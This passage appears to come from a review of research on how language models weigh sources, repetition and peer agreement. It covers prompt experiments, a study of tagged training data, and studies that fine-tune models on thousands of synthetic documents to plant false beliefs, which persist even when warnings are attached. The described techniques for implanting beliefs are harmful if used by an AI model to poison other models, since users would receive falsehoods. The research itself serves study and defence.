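Repeated wording may not be the whole cause, because a second table also adds a second item to the prompt. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of the number of items by presenting 160 words from one source either as one record or as four records of 40 words each, without repeating anything. Splitting the text moved four small models 10 to 33 points further towards the answer it supported. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record moved the models 9 to 32 points away from the answer the passages supported. Both effects had the same direction when the prompts were equal in length and layout. Models therefore seem to be influenced by how many pieces the evidence comes in, as well as by repeated wording.

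Four-year-olds did better than the models on the simplest version of this problem. In Kim and Spelke's experiment, they found a character who said "key" three times no more persuasive than one who said "brush" once. Adults are more like the models, as psychologists have found that people judge a statement more accurate if they have met it even once before. This is called the *illusory truth effect*. Schuster and colleagues cite an experiment in which this familiarity outweighed the credibility of the source. The parallel is loose, though, because people in such experiments usually see the statement on separate occasions, while a model has both copies in its input.

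### Instructions and fine-tuning

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to be influenced by simple repetition. This instruction moved the models' preferences back towards the agency, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. It worked better when one user's table was repeated than when two users agreed, which is sensible because a second user may be an independent source.

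They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B. An unchanged copy of the model (the teacher) sees each pair of tables once. The copy in training (the student) sees the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and learns to give the teacher's probabilities in both cases. Training minimizes

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second removes the effect of the extra copy. The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, and the researchers tested the model on government agencies and social media users. They combined the fine-tuning with a prompt that asked the model to consider credibility.

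| Gemma-3-4B (percentage points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift from repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, the method removed 79.2% of the repetition bias and kept 72.5% of the original preference. It also worked for kinds of source that the training did not include, so the model had learned more than a rule about newspapers.

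Still, this result comes from one small model and one table format. The training teaches a model to ignore extra copies, which is easier than working out whether repeated claims are independent. After fine-tuning, Gemma treated two users with separate tables more like two users who shared one. That is right if one user copied the other, but it discards evidence if both checked independently.

### When the prompt says who copied whom

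Metales and colleagues tested whether models give less weight to copied reports when told they are copies. They gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no way to know which claims were true, and they accepted true claims at about the same rates as false ones.

| False claims accepted | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three outlets, plus a note that all copied one story |
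|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

Llama gave more weight to a report when more outlets carried it, much as a young child does when more speakers agree, but not when one outlet repeated it. Yet the same model was among the 13 that Schuster tested, all of which favored a table that a single user had repeated. Schuster's models had to choose between two conflicting claims, whereas no source contradicted the report in Llama's task. Repetition bias therefore depends on the question as well as on the model.

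The two smaller models ignored the note about copying, and Gemini Pro responded too strongly to it. If two of three reports are copies, the three count as one, so Pro should have accepted about 64% of the claims. It rejected them all, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about how many witnesses there were.

Models can also miss copied claims when the wording changes. Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, although one writer could have produced all three. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models heavily discount exact repetitions. In GroupQA, a test described in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), paraphrases of one argument could persuade models more than documents that made different arguments.

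Stronger models do much better when the prompt states where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues increased the support for one claim in three steps. They repeated a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same observation, and finally gave that messenger a separate observation to report. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the share of cases in which a model chose the claim.

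| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

All four models gave the most weight to the separate observation, as a listener who tracks sources should. But a model may not do this consistently. In another part of the test, the sources' track records also varied. There, GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on those records, and separate observations made less than one point of difference.

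Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, compared the size of the discount with an exact calculation. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states how strongly reports from one source depend on each other, from 0 (separate errors) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth.

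| Dependence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but 3 of 5,952 cases. Haiku counted three fully dependent reports as almost three independent ones, while Qwen2.5-32B counted them as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna often returned the starting probability unchanged.

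Opus and Sol may have succeeded partly because Shao and colleagues let them reason briefly before answering, but turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. The prompt also contained every number needed for the calculation. But Opus and Sol still adjusted their weights to the degree of dependence when it was described in words.

They also tested the obvious remedy of telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent. When the reports were independent, it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate because it required them to ignore good evidence.

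Opus and Haiku differ much as adults and young children did in the experiment with jars of colored balls, where only the adults discounted shared evidence. Like adults, models seem to do worse when they have to notice a shared source on their own. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* reports that models give too much credit to several medical papers from one clinical trial. Recognizing that the papers share a trial is a separate skill from giving them the right amount of credit.

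### Models in groups

Developers increasingly run several models together, so a model's informants may be other models. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing a group agree on a wrong answer. They gave 12 open-weight models questions about lines, science and logic, each with a wrong answer that seven supposed peers all gave. On average, models abandoned their own answer for the group's in 13.3% of trials, compared with about 32% for people in Asch's experiments.

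The comparison is only rough, because Asch's participants faced a room of people and an easy question, while some of the models' questions were hard. Conforming is also not always wrong. If seven independent peers are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their agreement multiplies the odds that their answer is right by 1.5 to the seventh power, or about 17. That should persuade a listener who was 90% sure of the other answer. If all seven are copies of one model, they may deserve little more weight than one peer. The prompts didn't say how the peers had reached their answers, so a conformity rate cannot show whether the models deferred too much.

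Asking the models to reason first halved the rate to 6.7%. However, Soffer and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

Labeling the peers as members of the model's own group or a different one had a clearer effect. The groups were AI and human, two model families, or simply "Blue" and "Green". Some prompts also included one ally who gave the right answer.

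| Models that adopted the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from own group | Ally from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority from own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Majority from other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Like the models, people conform more to their own group than to another, but the difference is larger. In an experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, 58% of people conformed to their own group and 8% to another. The models differ more from people in how they respond to an ally. A single correct ally cut conformity in Asch's experiments to about 5.5%, and one dissenter also weakens a majority's influence on preschoolers. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference, and an ally from a different group made them more likely to follow a wrong majority from the models' own group.

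*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that three agents from one model family may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. A model should therefore give less weight to agreement among models from its own family, which are likely to share its mistakes. Soffer's models did the reverse, following a wrong majority from their own family in 16.4% of trials and a wrong majority of GPT models in 6.9%.

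A model that gives the group's answer may still keep some trace of its own. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to their peers ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. The researchers searched the models' internal activity for the premise behind the original answer. In Gemma agents that had given in, this signal was about a third as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them, and in Llama agents it was 6% as strong. But mentioning a rival premise weakened Llama's signal about as much even when the agent kept its answer, so a faint signal does not prove the model's belief has changed. The bridge-building task that Corriveau and Harris gave children was a better test of private belief.

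## Whether a source's reliability changes what a model absorbs in training

A false claim that a model absorbs in training can affect its answers to all its users. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a source's reliability changes what a model absorbs. Models trained on short artificial texts absorb more from a source that proved reliable earlier in training than from one that proved unreliable. But when thousands of realistic documents make the same false claim, the credibility of the claim's sources has little effect, and a model may absorb the claim as true even if every document warns that it is false.

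### Tags that earn a reputation

To test whether training can give a source a reputation, researchers need a source that starts without one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags, which are random six-character strings. They fine-tuned a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights in two stages.

The first stage of training contains definitions and answered questions. In the definition "kvbmqz xyz Cleopatra", "kvbmqz" is a tag and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. Other training texts answer questions about xyz, for example by giving xyz's occupation as queen. These answers fit Cleopatra, because definitions with this tag are always accurate. Definitions tagged "tjrwoh" are always wrong. For example, "abc" is defined as Socrates in one of them, but in the answers abc lived in the UK.

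No text mentions that one tag is reliable and the other isn't. The model can only pick this up by combining what it has already learned about Cleopatra and Socrates with definitions and answers from separate texts.

In the second stage, the researchers train the model on new definitions with both tags but no questions. They then test it on questions about the new aliases.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
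|---|---|---|
| First stage: definition | kvbmqz xyz Cleopatra | tjrwoh abc Socrates |
| First stage: answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Second stage: definition | kvbmqz bgn Darwin | tjrwoh qwe Curie |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

A model that has internalized both new definitions will answer that bgn and qwe were scientists. Pythia gave more answers that fitted the definition when the definition had the reliable tag, so the tags made a difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. It is meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, and it is implicit because ordinary next-token training produced the change without anyone designing it to.

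The data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. Each tag had about 1,000 definitions in the first stage and 320 in the second. The researchers replaced most dates with a decade or century, since an exact birthday could reveal who an alias referred to without any definition. They ran the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings of people. The effect was small but statistically significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

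The model's training error was nearly the same for reliable and unreliable definitions. It learned to reproduce the unreliable "tjrwoh qwe Curie" as well as the reliable "kvbmqz bgn Darwin", but used the unreliable one less when answering questions. A model can therefore learn to predict what an unreliable source will say without fully treating it as true.

### When the effect appears

In the main experiment, each tag was either always right or always wrong. When both tags were right half the time, the model correctly ignored them. The more informative the tags were, the more they affected what the model learned.

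When the tags were 95% informative, the model relied on them too much. It internalized false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true definitions with the usually unreliable one. It had also trained on five answers about each of these people, which contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A careful listener would have given those answers more weight than how reliable the tag usually was.

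The second stage also introduced a third tag. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that had this tag than with those that had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the model predicted the unfamiliar tag badly, and the larger errors led to larger changes in its weights. When the model trained on all the data in a single stage, it did better with the reliable tag than with the third one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model learns less from a source with a bad record than from one with a good record, but weaker evidence that it learns more from a source with a good record than from one with no record.

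In tests of all six orders of tag, alias and person, the tags made a difference on the direct question only when the person came last. If the alias follows the person, the model learns to get from Cleopatra to xyz but not the reverse.

If the tag comes last, as in "xyz Cleopatra kvbmqz", the model predicts "Cleopatra" before it reaches the tag. In that order, the tag had no effect on the direct question and only a weak effect on the others. This could be a problem with ordinary writing, where the source often comes after the claim, as in "the minister has resigned, the *Herald* reported".

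The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. That may be because larger models have learned more facts, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that the definition of abc is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in three other language models and in a network that classifies images. A very small model trained from scratch on definitions of numbers showed it weakly, so the effect does not require pretraining on internet text.

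### How a tag could change learning

One explanation is about the direction in which training changes the weights. For any piece of text, the *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Suppose the model takes a step of size η on a definition with gradient g₁, and a question about the same alias has gradient g₂. The step changes the error on the question by approximately

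−η × |g₁| × |g₂| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0, and the model can memorize "tjrwoh qwe Curie" without becoming any more likely to answer that qwe was a scientist.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions. Training usually uses one small batch of examples at a time, and there is theoretical reason to think that this favors weights for which different examples have similar gradients. Aligning a false definition with its questions makes the model's answers worse, while aligning a true one does little harm. The model could therefore come to treat the two tags differently, including when they appear on new definitions.

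The researchers tested this by taking a model that had completed only the first stage and measuring its gradients for definitions and questions from the second. The gradients for definitions were better aligned with those for questions when the definitions had the reliable tag. The theory also predicts that larger batches should weaken the effect, and they did. The effect almost disappeared when a single batch held nearly the whole dataset. However, larger batches also made the model worse at everything, so the batch-size result is hard to interpret.

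Alignment is also a limited explanation because, according to the formula, a definition improves the answers to its questions only if the gradients are aligned. Finding the alignment is therefore close to finding the effect again, and it remains unclear why training aligns the gradients more for one tag than for the other.

The other explanation is that the model stores both kinds of definition in its weights but retrieves mainly the reliable ones. During the first stage, retrieving definitions that have the reliable tag helps the model answer questions, so it learns to retrieve from wherever it stores them. New definitions with the same tag would be stored in a similar place.

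If the model retrieved a definition's tag before using the definition, its activations should contain some trace of the tag when it answers a question. Probes could detect which tag had introduced an alias when the alias came before the tag, but with the usual word order they could not detect even whether the alias had a definition. The model therefore probably doesn't normally answer by retrieving the tag, though a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The model might also retrieve information only from where it stores reliable definitions, and so get nothing useful for other aliases.

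If the model really has lost the tag, it cannot reject an earlier claim once the source proves unreliable, the way the five-year-olds did in the Mido task.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes implicit meta-learning as a kind of inference, in which the source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its claims agree or disagree with other training data. This is a good description of what the model achieves, but it fits both mechanisms.

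A simpler interpretation is that the model learns to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the tags with those words and skipped the first stage. The model then did better after "is" than after "is not" on questions asking for a name, but not on questions about a person's attributes, such as the country they lived in.

### Favoring text that agrees with other text

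Two studies from 2024 suggest how models might learn about sources from less artificial cues. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in one version and in Paris in 1803 in the other. The two versions were in different styles, with five texts for each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on both versions, then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability.

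| Styles compared | Model favored the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model still favored newspapers over novels 64.8% of the time when the researchers rewrote the short, plain test sentences in the style of a novel, so the similarity in style between newspapers and the original test sentences probably doesn't fully explain the preference. The preference also varied by type of fact. With the plain test sentences, the model favored the newspaper version 80% of the time for birth dates but only 55% for employers.

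Formal text might also just be easier to learn from. The model learned facts from newspapers and scientific reports faster even when nothing contradicted them, and a sentence that begins "Once upon a time" may contain unrelated words that make the fact harder to learn.

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, that models learn more from kinds of text that tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, that contradicted each other about every person. For some people, the training data also included neutral texts, most of which supported group A. For the others, it contained just one text from each group. The model came to favor group A's claims about these others too, and the preference grew with the share of neutral texts that supported A. When the neutral texts were evenly divided, the model had no preference.

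This is similar to the tag experiment, since the model learned which sources agreed with other text and applied what it learned to new claims. It could do so even when the sources differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

Li and colleagues then reversed the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the neutral texts supported each style equally often, and the model favored novels when nine out of ten neutral texts supported them. This is hard to explain if formal text is simply easier to learn from.

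Like the truth signal in Ravfogel's small model, this preference follows the majority, so a website full of popular myths could earn more trust than a specialist who corrects them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories could support each other and teach a model to trust the people who spread them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether labeling training text can help a model store information selectively. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how much information each model stored. One-eighth of the training text was useful, meaning it described a limited number of people, each of whom appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk about so many people that the same one would rarely appear twice.

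The junk reduced the amount of useful information a model could store by up to a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the loss was only a factor of 2. Models trained with the token stored as much after 300 encounters with each person as models trained without junk stored after 100.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that domain names such as wikipedia.org could help models identify the best parts of their training data. Developers have since tried adding web addresses during pretraining. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the junk biographies were just as true as the useful ones. The token marked people who would appear again in the training data, so remembering their details was useful. A label on a much-repeated rumor could help a model remember the rumor in the same way.

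### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

Slocum and colleagues used training data that looked more like ordinary documents. In their method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one model writes thousands of documents that support a claim, and another model is trained on them. The researchers tested 24 false claims of four kinds. For each claim, they started from a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote 40,000 news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture.

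| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the model's knowledge ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

The tests of belief covered more than whether a model could repeat the claim. After training on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model might have to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. In the hardest test of its judgment, it read descriptions of the true and false worlds and decided which was more likely to be real. Models usually adopted the false beliefs, and they tended to keep all but the most implausible ones when another model argued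 against them.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the sources mattered by having Claude revise the documents in four ways. The first version attributed the information to famous, credible people and institutions, the second attributed it to believable fictional ones, and the third removed all names and affiliations. All three produced about the same level of belief. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday words, which reduced belief somewhat, especially when the model had to compare the two worlds. But the loss of authority may not have been the cause, because the descriptions of those worlds were highly technical and the rewriting had also made the documents more generic.

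Other changes had more effect. Models were more likely to treat a claim as true when the documents stated it clearly and contradicted each other less. A wider variety of documents made models more likely to apply the claim to related problems, but made little difference to their answers to direct questions. The documents' realism mattered much less.

These models usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though implausible claims needed more. The probability a model assigned to a claim before training predicted well whether it would come to believe it. In the formula for updating on testimony, the models responded to p, the claim's prior probability, and hardly at all to r, the reliability of its source.

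### Warnings that do not work

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model is less likely to believe a claim when its training documents say the claim is false. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also identified the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet the model easily found the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

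Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same failure in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B. One set of documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, with repeated warnings that the story was untrue. Before training, the model gave answers consistent with such stories 2.5% of the time. After training on documents full of warnings, it did so 88.6% of the time. The Sheeran story is an egregious falsehood, so Slocum's finding that warnings work better for egregious claims may not hold for every model.

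The model also applied the story to new questions. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, an article about the experiments, reports that when trained models were asked who would win a race between Sheeran and a man who runs the 100 meters in 12 seconds, they picked Sheeran by a wide margin. Models also believed the claims when the documents presented them as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. This is stronger evidence against source-sensitive trust than Slocum's experiment with names, because a conspiracy website gives readers a positive reason for doubt that a document with no names doesn't.

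Similarly, some young children kept following an informant's advice after an experimenter had introduced her as a "big liar". But the children had trouble using the warning when they needed to answer, whereas the models could use such a warning in a prompt and failed only when it appeared during training.

Corrections that supplied the true answer worked better than warnings. When the documents added that the American sprinter Noah Lyles had won the race, and made similar corrections to the other stories, belief in the six claims fell to an average of 39.9%. The model may not have given these corrections any more weight than the warnings. They may have worked better because they trained it to produce Lyles's name, whereas a warning that Sheeran did not win gave it no other winner to learn.

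An instruction to pretend did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations instead of documents, and each conversation began with an instruction saying that the information was false but the model must pretend it was true. When they left the instruction out after training, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suggest that training had changed how the model behaves when playing a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was much less effective at the top of a document.

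Slocum and colleagues also put a meaningless marker at the start of every synthetic document in their main experiments. Models trained without the marker or the ordinary web pages tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. Models trained with both brought it up much less often but believed it about as firmly. A marker can therefore affect when a model mentions a claim without much affecting whether the model believes it.

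### Why the experiments disagree

Most obviously, the tags had a track record in the training data, while the famous institutions did not. In the first stage of the tag experiment, Pythia could predict about 2,000 people's answers better by treating the two tags differently. Treating a real university differently from an invented one did not help the model predict Slocum's documents. The model could have learned to do this in pretraining, but respected names appear there in fiction, satire and false rumors as well as in accurate reports. An invented institute with a plausible name also resembles a real one in most ways a model could have learned to recognize.

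Warnings in pretraining data may also be unreliable. One commenter on *Negation Neglect* points out that the data contains a lot of text labeled "fake news", and that a model might do better to learn a rule other than believing such labels. If people often deny things that are true, a denial is weak evidence that a claim is false. Writers also rarely say that a document is false and then argue sincerely for its claims, so a model will have had little training in how to treat such documents.

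Informal experiments by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, fit this explanation. Stating that a document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a well-known fiction writer or quoting a credible expert's denial significantly reduced belief. A model was probably trained on plenty of that writer's work and learned that its events don't carry over to other texts. The fiction-writer result is hard to reconcile with Mayne's finding that models believed stories labeled as fiction, unless a familiar author is a much stronger cue than a general label.

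The experiments also differ in the amount of repetition. In the tag experiment, the model saw one short definition of each new alias ten times, whereas Slocum's models saw 40,000 documents about one claim. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition in prompts could reverse a model's preference for one source over another, and something similar could happen in training.

As an illustration, suppose that each document from a credible source removes 0.04% of a model's remaining doubt about a claim, and each document from a dubious source removes half as much. If a is the fraction removed and n the number of documents, belief is

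1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| Documents | Belief, credible source | Belief, dubious source |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 55% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the model trusts one source twice as much as the other throughout, but an experimenter who tested it only after 40,000 documents would see no difference. Scores on Slocum's simplest questions were close to this ceiling. But the models were still improving on egregious claims and on the comparison of the two worlds, so a strong effect of credibility would probably have been visible there. Repetition could still have hidden a modest effect.

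Repetition in training can also outweigh the truth when the sources are unnamed, as Krestnikov found with false rules that were more common than the correct ones. Thousands of copies of a rumor may affect a model more than one accurate report, even if the model gives each copy less weight. A developer who wants models to favor good sources therefore has to consider how many documents carry each claim as well as where they came from.

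The form of the text may also matter. In "tjrwoh qwe Curie", the tag is right beside the claim and is one of only three items. In a document of about 500 tokens, a professor's name or a warning at the top is a small part of the text, while the false claim and its consequences appear throughout. Training rewards the model for predicting all of that text, which the model can do either by learning that the claim holds only in documents with a warning or by learning the claim itself. Learning the claim itself may require a simpler change to the weights. Real articles that debunk a rumor usually focus on the evidence against it, so a model trained on them may be less likely to absorb the rumor.

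The experiments also differ in where the conflicting information came from. Li's two newspapers contradicted each other about people the model knew nothing about, so even a weak preference for one newspaper could decide the answer. Slocum's documents all agreed with one another and conflicted only with what the model had learned earlier.

Researchers could separate these explanations by combining the two methods. They could give one tag a good record and another a bad one, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, then put the tags on realistic documents about new claims, using from ten to 40,000 documents. If the tags worked at every number of documents, then a track record was what Slocum's documents lacked. If they worked for ten documents but not for thousands, repetition was overriding the effect of the source. If they failed even for ten, the effect may depend on sentences so short that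 the tag is hard to miss.

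## Ways to train models to take account of sources

A child can usually see who is talking, but a language model in pretraining often lacks this information because developers tend to discard a page's web address before training on its text. Developers can help a model take account of sources by keeping the address. They can also remove poor sources, or train a model to use reliability ratings, cite the documents it learned from, or give accurate answers. Most experiments on these methods measured something other than truthfulness, such as how quickly a model learned.

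### Keeping the web address

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of pretraining, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" comes before each document. The model reads the address but is trained to predict only the document. The addresses are then dropped for the last 10% so that the model learns to work without them. This stage is necessary, because a model that saw addresses throughout pretraining averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when it had to answer without them, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary pretraining.

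A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% across a set of tests after training with MeCo on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data. Most of the tests cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, MeCo scored 38.5% and the ordinary model 35.2%. That difference could be chance, because the test had at most 1,000 questions and there was only one training run for each method. The ordinary model also reached 37.8% with more training data, so MeCo may just have produced a better model overall.

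Gao and colleagues then put web addresses before the test questions. On a test of common sense, the model got 54.7% of questions right with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Most of the difference between the two sites therefore came from the trivia site's address raising the score, perhaps because quiz pages resemble test questions and not because they are reliable. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved scores, which makes addresses easy to forge, because a name only has to sound right.

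MeCo worked equally well when the researchers replaced each address with a random string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0", which shows that two documents come from the same site but not what the site is. The model might still have learned which strings were reliable, as Pythia did with random tags. But topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked almost as well (56.6%), and they contain no information about who wrote a page. So a label can speed up learning by grouping similar documents, even if it contains no information about reliability.

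Two follow-up studies each trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One of them, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025), found that full web addresses let the model match ordinary training with 40% less data, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Quality ratings and broad topic labels didn't help. The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, perhaps because they used different data and scored the tests differently.

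In November, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that quality ratings and topic labels did help if they were detailed enough.

| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality rating, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality rating, finer scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, unlimited categories | 47.3% |
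| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1% |

These differences are small, and none of the nine tests measures truthfulness. "Quality" here is a rating of how educational a page is, given by a program trained on another language model's ratings, so a clear explanation of a popular myth could score well. Addresses also help partly because their endings often summarize the page, as in "wiki/Bill_Gates", which makes the text easier to predict regardless of who published it.

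Labels can still help when sources disagree because each is right about its own place or time. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that models pretrained on news labeled with where it came from were modestly but consistently better at choosing the answer that fits a given place. It suggests that publication dates could similarly help with questions like "Who is the president?" At least one developer already labels its data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes putting each text's type, language, domain and source before it in pretraining.

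None of these studies tested whether a label reduces how much a model believes a bad source. Researchers could test this by including a false claim in the pretraining data only under a disreputable site's address, then asking the model about the claim with no address in the prompt. *Negation Neglect* gives some reason for pessimism, since its models came to believe claims that the documents attributed to a debunked conspiracy website. But those models saw the attributions only in fine-tuning, and a model that saw addresses throughout pretraining would have far more opportunity to learn what they imply about reliability.

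### Teaching a model to use reliability ratings

A model may repeat a source's claims even when it can identify the source as poor. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models a single untrustworthy document and told them to ignore such sources and answer "I don't know" if they had nothing better. Every model could identify the more reliable kinds of source, yet all failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's claim almost every time. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) found that models used source names in only 3% of responses, even when told to cite the origin of each claim.

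Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tried to close this gap with a method called *credibility-aware generation*. They labeled documents as having high, medium or low credibility, then gave GPT-3.5 the right answer and had it explain how the documents and labels supported that answer. They fine-tuned small models on about 15,000 of these examples. The training labels reflected only how relevant each document was to the question, but the researchers hoped the models would learn to use labels for other purposes too.

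One test had 480 questions about the news. For each real article, the prompt also contained three fake ones written by language models. Real articles had a high label and fake ones a low label.

| Correct answers on the news test | No labels in prompt | Labels in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned without labels | 33% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B, credibility-aware | – | 44% |
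| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 20% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, credibility-aware | – | 61% |

This test does measure whether answers are true. For Llama, though, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on similar questions, and the credibility training added only about 6 points. There was no such comparison for Mistral. The labels were also perfect, so deleting every article with a low label would have removed all the fake ones. Pan and colleagues argue against deletion because real ratings are imprecise, so deleting documents based on them would sometimes remove useful ones. *ReliableRAG* (2026), a later method for weighing documents by credibility, treats perfect scores as an upper bound and tests scores assigned by another model.

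The equivalent for a child is an adult saying that somebody is honest or a liar. The child then doesn't need to observe that person's track record but, like a model, still has to learn to act on this information.

A single rating cannot capture how a source's reliability varies by subject. Suppose 90% of a website's claims are about engineering and 95% of those are right, while the other 10% are about diet and only half of those are right. Overall, the site is right about 90% of the time. If a model applied that figure to a diet claim it considered 20% likely, seeing the claim on the site would raise its estimate to 69%. The estimate should stay at 20%, because the site's diet claims are wrong as often as they are right. Knowing the publisher's name can help. Khan's models preferred the *New England Journal of Medicine* for health but not for computer vision, which they could not have done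 if they had seen only the rating "high".

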